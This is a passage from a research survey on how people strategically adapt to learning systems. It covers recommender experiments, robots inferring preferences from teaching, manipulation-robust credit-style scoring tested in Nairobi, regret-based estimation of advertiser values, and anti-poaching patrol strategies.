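| 0% | 10.50 |
| 10% | 9.85 |
| 25% | 8.88 |
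| 50% | 7.25 |
| 100% | 4.00 |

Once about 8% of the high-value buyers are strategic, learning earns less than always asking 10, which earns 10 on average. At 50%, it also earns less than always asking 4. These figures depend on the invented prices, but they illustrate why the exact share matters so much. Because play was still converging, it is also unclear whether the honest participants were slow to see the advantage of hiding or would never have hidden.

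### Listeners who know that an algorithm is learning

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave differently when a recommender will learn from them. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online, then excluded those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, which left 657. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

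At the start, the experimenters told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually picked songs at random for everyone, so better recommendations couldn't explain the differences between groups.

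| Group | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Told that likes and dislikes count more | Told nothing new | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| Told that listening time counts more | Told nothing new | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes |
| Promised recommendations | Not promised any | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds, about 18% less time per song |

Participants who believed that likes counted more rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who believed that listening time counted more rated 6.4. A recommender that assumed ratings depended only on musical taste would infer that the first group had nearly twice as many strong opinions about music.

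Cen and colleagues argue that their participants weren't only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, but participants who read them still used likes less. The promise of recommendations also led to 6.9 more clicks on controls that no instructions mentioned, such as pause.

Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction between the promise of recommendations and the information about the algorithm on any measure, which is harder to square with strategic behaviour. If people were acting strategically, the information should matter most to those who expect recommendations, because the others gain nothing by influencing the algorithm. Cen and colleagues suggest that people carry over habits and beliefs from platforms such as Spotify. That is plausible, but so is a wish to help, since someone who hears that an algorithm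 learns from likes may provide more of them as a courtesy.

People who used music platforms more than once a week responded more strongly to the promise, giving 4.7 extra likes and dislikes compared with 1.5 for other participants. This fits the idea that people put more effort into influencing a system when they have more to gain. This evidence is weaker than the main results because Cen and colleagues chose the comparison after leaving out a survey question they had planned to use. They had also expected younger people to be more strategic, but found no consistent difference. Participants under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older ones tended to click more.

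In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they behave strategically on real platforms. Some ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it, and others keep separate accounts for different moods. The survey question gave examples of such behavior, which may have prompted some of these answers.

### Showing instead of doing

The listeners were mostly trying to help the algorithm learn their taste, so they were more like teachers than like buyers who refuse a good price. In two experiments reported in *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people systematically changed their behaviour when teaching, in ways that a Bayesian model of teaching had predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also worked better on these demonstrations than on ordinary ones, even though it assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. Hadfield-Menell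 and colleagues had found the same benefit with simulated teachers that knew exactly how the robot learned.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it. A *literal* person simply pursues the objective, and a literal robot assumes that people do this. A *pedagogic* person acts to teach a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people do this. The paper proves that a pedagogic robot with a literal person does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

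An invented example illustrates why. A robot watches a woman make herself one drink and then makes drinks for her. It knows that she either drinks only coffee or likes coffee and tea equally, and it considers these two possibilities equally likely. The robot makes excellent tea and mediocre coffee. Its coffee is worth 3 to her in either case, while its tea is worth 5 if she drinks both and nothing otherwise. The robot can also ask what she drinks, but this annoys her slightly and subtracts 0.5 from the value she gets.

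If a person drinks both coffee and tea and isn't thinking about the robot, she makes coffee half the time. A literal robot that sees her make coffee therefore puts the chance that she drinks only coffee at two thirds, and it does best by asking. If she wants to teach this robot that she drinks both, she will always make tea. A pedagogic robot expects this, so when it sees her make coffee, it concludes that she never drinks tea and serves coffee without asking.

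| | She is literal | She is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 3.625 | 3.75 |
| Pedagogic robot | 3.5 | 4 |

A pedagogic robot, which assumes that people choose their actions to teach it, does best when the person is teaching and worst when the person is just choosing what they want. It can then draw a firm conclusion from a choice that wasn't meant to teach it anything. A literal robot, which doesn't assume it is being taught, sometimes asks an unnecessary question.

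The general argument has two steps, and both rely on the person and the robot sharing a goal. A pedagogic person picks the best response to a literal robot, so this pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot (3.75 versus 3.625). A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot (3.625 versus 3.5).

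This makes the literal assumption safer when the robot is wrong, but not necessarily better on average. In the example, the robot should expect teaching if more than a third of people teach. It would also have to know how they teach, and real people may not follow the pedagogic model. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* therefore also tests the effects of wrong assumptions on data from human teaching.

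The argument doesn't extend to opponents. Its first step holds because a person responding to a literal robot tries to help it, but a poacher responding to literal rangers will try to mislead them.

### Small stakes and short sessions

Strategic theory predicts almost no deception in the online poaching game. Each participant supplied about one attack in 40, so a misleading choice would barely have changed the next patrol and could have cost them part of a 50-cent bonus. The difference between 75% and 52% instead comes from participants reacting to luck, which a fully strategic poacher wouldn't do. The game therefore provides good evidence of how people adapt to new patrols, but little evidence of how often they would lie to a learner studying them individually.

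The music experiment can't show how much people would sacrifice, either, because they give up almost nothing by clicking "like". Spending less time on songs they enjoy is a real sacrifice, and people who expected recommendations did spend less time on each song. But if participants were strategic about listening time, those told that it counted more should have stayed longer with songs they liked and skipped the others sooner. The evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06). Cen and colleagues didn't estimate the participants' preferences, so they had no prediction of how large these effects should be.

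Low stakes probably make people look less strategic than they would be in a factory or a market. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, a fivefold increase in incentives made early play more strategic. Short sessions may also make people look less strategic, since hiding developed gradually in that experiment. On the other hand, Cen's participants were told what the algorithm would learn from, and the online poachers could look up the patrol probabilities. People outside the laboratory have to work such things out for themselves, and they often get them wrong.

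Ten minutes of music is also too short for a lasting change in taste, and an experiment that could detect one might have to run for months. Deception would be easier to test. Researchers could give each participant their own learner and vary how many rounds follow the learning period. In Gan and colleagues' example with two types of poacher, lying lowers the poacher's payoff by 0.8 per raid during the test and raises it by 1 per raid afterwards, if he can then stop pretending. With a test of ten raids, a fully strategic poacher would lie if he expected more than eight later raids. If most people lied only when they expected at least 50, rangers could safely learn from much longer periods of honest behaviour than the theory allows.

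## Field experiments and records from deployed systems

Laboratory experiments show that people adapt to a learner, but they don't show how much this harms a deployed system. Lenders who score applicants by how they use their phones can lose a lot of money this way. In a case Bloomberg reported in 2015, a fraudster spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards. After working out the algorithm, the fraudster took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

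For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates such a lender and tried it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They believe theirs is the first real-world test of a decision rule trained to anticipate manipulation.

### From phone use to a payment

Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people based on whether they seemed to have a given characteristic, such as a high income. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and the apps people opened. Each week it sent every participant a "challenge" that explained how to earn money. In control weeks, pay did not depend on how people used their phones.

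The researchers fitted the ordinary rule to data from these control weeks using LASSO, a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients and drops weak features. They allowed at most three features so that people could read the rule on a small screen. For income, the rule started from about 301 Kenyan shillings (a shilling was worth about one US cent), added 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent.

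Phone use predicted people's characteristics poorly. In regressions on a slightly longer list of features, it explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so any rule based on phone use would make large errors even if nobody tried to influence it.

### Measuring what each change costs

Björkegren and colleagues assume that everyone has a natural level n of each behaviour, and that moving to another level x costs them ½c(x − n)². If a rule pays β per unit, the best response is

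x = n + β/c

To estimate c, the researchers paid people to change one behaviour at a time, choosing the behaviour and the amount at random. Some amounts were negative. One challenge offered 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. For each extra cent offered per text, people sent about 24.5 more texts a week. When the payment was for the number of people they called during working hours, each extra cent raised that number by only 0.5, a response 49 times smaller. Both figures have wide margins of error, so the ratio is rough.

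| Behaviour | Estimated c | Predicted change at 0.5 cents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 14.3 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 8.8 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.1 |

People also differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found this 9% easier, and the person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as the person at the 10th.

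Variation in how much people change their texting makes the rule less accurate than the average change does. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the payer could adjust the starting amount and the rule would work as before. But if some people cut 5 texts and others 20, someone with a low count may be rich or just good at gaming the rule.

The adaptation-aware rule minimises the expected squared error after people have responded:

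average of (y − α − β(n + β/c))²

Here y is the payment the person should get, α is the starting amount, and c varies from person to person. For income, this reduced the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107. It also removed texts received from the formula, added a deduction of 0.121 for evening texts, and left the payment for calls almost unchanged at 0.542. A typical person would now respond to the deduction for texts sent by sending about 3 fewer texts, instead of 11 fewer.

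Easily changed behaviours can still be useful. If the people who can change them most easily are also the ones the payer is looking for, gaming the rule helps to identify them, so the method can give these behaviours more weight.

### What happened when people saw the rule

In the last phase, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a target characteristic and one of the two rules, either hidden or disclosed. People with a hidden rule were told only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The others also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars, pooled over the targets.

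| | Ordinary rule | Adaptation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Forecast for a disclosed rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Observed with a hidden rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Observed with a disclosed rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed adaptation-aware rule had 9% more error than the hidden ordinary rule and 11% more than its own hidden version. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant for all targets together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495), where each version had fewer than 100 weekly observations.

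People who hadn't been told the rule had the same reason to game it but didn't know how. About 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the incentives, compared with 26% when the rule was disclosed. For example, people trying to look rich under the hidden income rule sent more texts on average, even though it penalised them for texting. These estimates are noisy, and most individual changes were not significant. Secrecy seems to have worked for a week at a time, but the fraudster with the SIM cards had months to adapt.

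The model of behaviour ranked the rules correctly but overestimated the damage to the ordinary rule, predicting an error of 7.78 when the actual error was 4.64. It was much more accurate about the adaptation-aware rule. That rule gives people less reason to change their behaviour, so mistakes about how hard it is for them to do so probably matter less.

The size of the benefit may not be typical. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured targets for which the two rules differed, which was not in their pre-analysis plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are easier to manipulate. They also had to use preliminary cost estimates, and most of the rules represented differences in gaming ability incorrectly. By their calculation, the median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected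 from the corrected version.

Random assignment can separate adaptation from other causes of drift, because a holiday or a change in the price of calls would affect people with hidden and disclosed rules alike. The comparison with control weeks is less reliable because most of those weeks came earlier. Missing data could also bias the results. Participants opted in before they saw their challenge, so the rule couldn't influence that decision, but they uploaded their data afterwards. The analysis leaves out anyone who didn't upload, and people who expected to earn little had less reason to upload.

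### Cheaper substitutes for the experiment

Retraining doesn't require measuring costs, but it did poorly in simulations based on the costs from Kenya. Its error was close to that of the adaptation-aware rule after about four rounds, then began to rise. For intelligence, the error eventually exceeded what it would have been if the payer had never retrained.

Keeping old data can help, though slowly. In an invented example from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, a learner that used only the latest data kept alternating between high and low weights on one behaviour. A learner that kept all its data got close to equilibrium, but only after announcing more than 1,000 rules.

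Another option is to ask people to guess the costs. The researchers surveyed 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, about how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Using these estimates still reduced the forecast error of a disclosed income rule from 3.88 to 3.64, compared with 3.59 using measured costs. The estimates made no real difference for intelligence.

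### What carries over to learned rewards

The app learned to classify people rather than to infer what they wanted. But the researchers still had to estimate part of people's reward to predict how they would respond. In the model, this reward is the payment minus the cost of changing behaviour. The single-behaviour challenges provided the variation needed for the estimate, much as new patrol schedules do for the rangers.

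In the experiment, responses to simple incentives helped predict which of two more complex rules would work better, before anyone had faced either rule. This supports one hope behind reward learning. However, the forecast for the ordinary rule was poor, which suggests more caution about predicting how large a response will be.

The researchers had two advantages that the rangers lack. They paid in money, so they knew the value of each incentive in shillings. Participants also had little reason to mislead them during training. Someone who pretended that sending texts was difficult would have lost that week's earnings and barely changed an estimate based on more than 1,000 people. A gang that carries out most of the raids in a reserve would have much more influence over what the rangers learn.

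### Advertisers who are still learning

Search engines auction advertising space beside their results. An analyst who sees the bids can try to infer how much a click is worth to each advertiser. The usual approach assumes a Nash equilibrium, which is doubtful when advertisers are still experimenting.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each advertiser learns well enough to have low regret. Here regret is how much more the advertiser would have earned with the best single bid, if everyone else had bid as they did. For a value of v per click, it is

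regret(v) = max over b of [v × (clicks(b) − clicks) − (cost(b) − cost)]

where clicks(b) and cost(b) are what the advertiser would have received and paid if it had always bid b. The analyst can calculate both by rerunning the recorded auctions with a different bid.

With invented numbers, suppose an advertiser bid $1 all week.

| Bid | Clicks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 60 | $20 |
| $1 (actual bid) | 100 | $60 |
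| $2 | 130 | $120 |

Bidding $2 would have brought 30 more clicks for another $60, so the advertiser has no regret about not bidding $2 if a click is worth $2 or less. Bidding $0.50 would have saved $40 but lost 40 clicks, so the advertiser has no regret about not bidding $0.50 if a click is worth at least $1. Every value from $1 to $2 is therefore consistent with zero regret, and this range is much like a feasible reward set.

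If the higher bid had cost only $80 in total, the extra 30 clicks would have cost $20, so an advertiser with no regret would value a click at no more than $0.67. The lower bid still implies a value of at least $1. No value makes $1 the best bid, so an analyst who insisted on a best response could not estimate the advertiser's value. The regret method picks about $0.86, where the advertiser could have earned only $5.71 more by bidding differently. Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value with the lowest ratio of regret to value, which gives the same answer here.

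"Econometrics for Learning Agents" estimates bidders' values from data on Microsoft's search advertising auctions, showing that an analyst can apply its method to a real market without assuming equilibrium. But such records contain bids rather than true values, so an analyst can't use them to check whether the estimates are right.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the method in an experiment where they set each participant's value. The 120 participants bid in groups of five for five advertising positions, with click rates from 2% to 38%. The researchers calculated each participant's regret for every value from 1 to 60 and took the value with the lowest regret as the estimate. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from methods that assume equilibrium.

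The errors depended on the players' values. Players with high values came close to minimising their regret, while those with low values bid too much, which would make their values look higher than they were. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) points out that some participants had values so low that a rational bidder would have dropped out. Perhaps they kept bidding because they had come to take part in an auction.

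In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti relax the assumption by treating low-regret sequences of bids as more likely than high-regret ones, much as a softmax assigns higher probability to better actions. Their method gave more precise estimates than either minimising regret or assuming equilibrium.

Low regret is a reasonable assumption for advertisers who are slow to learn, but it fails for those who mislead the seller. The strategic buyer who valued an item at 10 refused it at 7 and then bought it at 4, gaining 6. If those prices had been fixed, she would have gained 9 by buying both times, so her regret is 3. Any value from 4 to 7 would give zero regret. The method does not account for her refusal lowering the second price, so it rules out her true value.

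Market records also make it hard to distinguish learning from changes in value. An advertiser might reduce its bids because it has learned that lower ones work nearly as well, or because its product has gone out of season. The experiment held values fixed, which rules out the second explanation.

*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* applies the method to advertisers on the property website Zillow, which recommended bids that they could ignore. The paper infers each advertiser's value from its bids, then compares the regret from those bids with the regret the advertiser would have had if it had followed the recommendations. This comparison tends to favour the advertiser's own bids, because the inferred value is the one that makes those bids look best.

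### Poachers after the patrols change

Researchers have simulated poachers in Lobéké and recruited people online to play them, but only field records can show how real poachers respond to patrols. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) analyses poaching data and reports the first confirmation of *deterrence*, where patrols make poachers less likely to attack, in green security (the protection of wildlife and other natural resources). This supports the basic assumption that poachers respond to what rangers do.

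But poaching can fall where rangers patrol without falling overall, because the poachers may have moved. Patrol records can easily miss this *displacement*, since rangers find snares only where they look. In the following invented case, the rangers move some of their patrols from the second valley to the first.

| | Snares before | Snares after | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
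| First valley | 20 | 12 | 10 (50%) | 9 (75%) |
| Second valley | 10 | 18 | 5 (50%) | 4.5 (25%) |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 15 | 13.5 |

The patrols prevented no snares, and poachers moved eight to the second valley, but the records show a 10% fall, with small declines in both valleys. To see what happened, the rangers would need to know what share of snares they find at each level of patrolling, which they could estimate by hiding harmless decoys.

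Poaching may fall for reasons unrelated to patrols, such as heavy rain or a drop in black-market prices. Rangers also often patrol most where they already expect trouble, so comparing heavily and lightly patrolled areas would mix up the effect of patrols with the reasons for sending them. Randomly choosing which areas get extra patrols would solve this, provided that rangers also checked whether poachers had moved to neighbouring areas.

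People can also learn from enforcement how to evade it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites a study by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) of fish vendors in Chile under a ban on selling an endangered fish. More enforcement could help vendors learn how inspectors operated and undermine the ban more effectively. If poachers learn in the same way, a new patrol schedule may deter them most before they understand it.

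When records leave this much doubt about how poachers behave, rangers can choose a patrol strategy that does reasonably well under every plausible model of that behavior. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* proposes a method, MIRROR, for finding one. A strategy's regret under a given model is how much worse it does than the best strategy for that model. MIRROR looks for the strategy whose largest regret across the models is smallest, and it accounts for the effect of today's patrols on later attacks.

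The earlier reserve example shows how much this can help. If the rangers don't know whether the river and ridge are worth 3 and 2 to the poachers or 10 and 9, they could lose 0.80 per raid by planning for 3 and 2. If they send about 55% of patrols to the river, they lose at most about 0.05 in either case, without any further learning. No compromise keeps the loss that small when the visitors could be either hikers or poachers.

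The paper evaluates MIRROR on poaching data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Past data can show how well a patrol strategy would do if poachers behaved as a fitted model predicts, but rangers would have to use the strategy in the park to find out how poachers actually respond.
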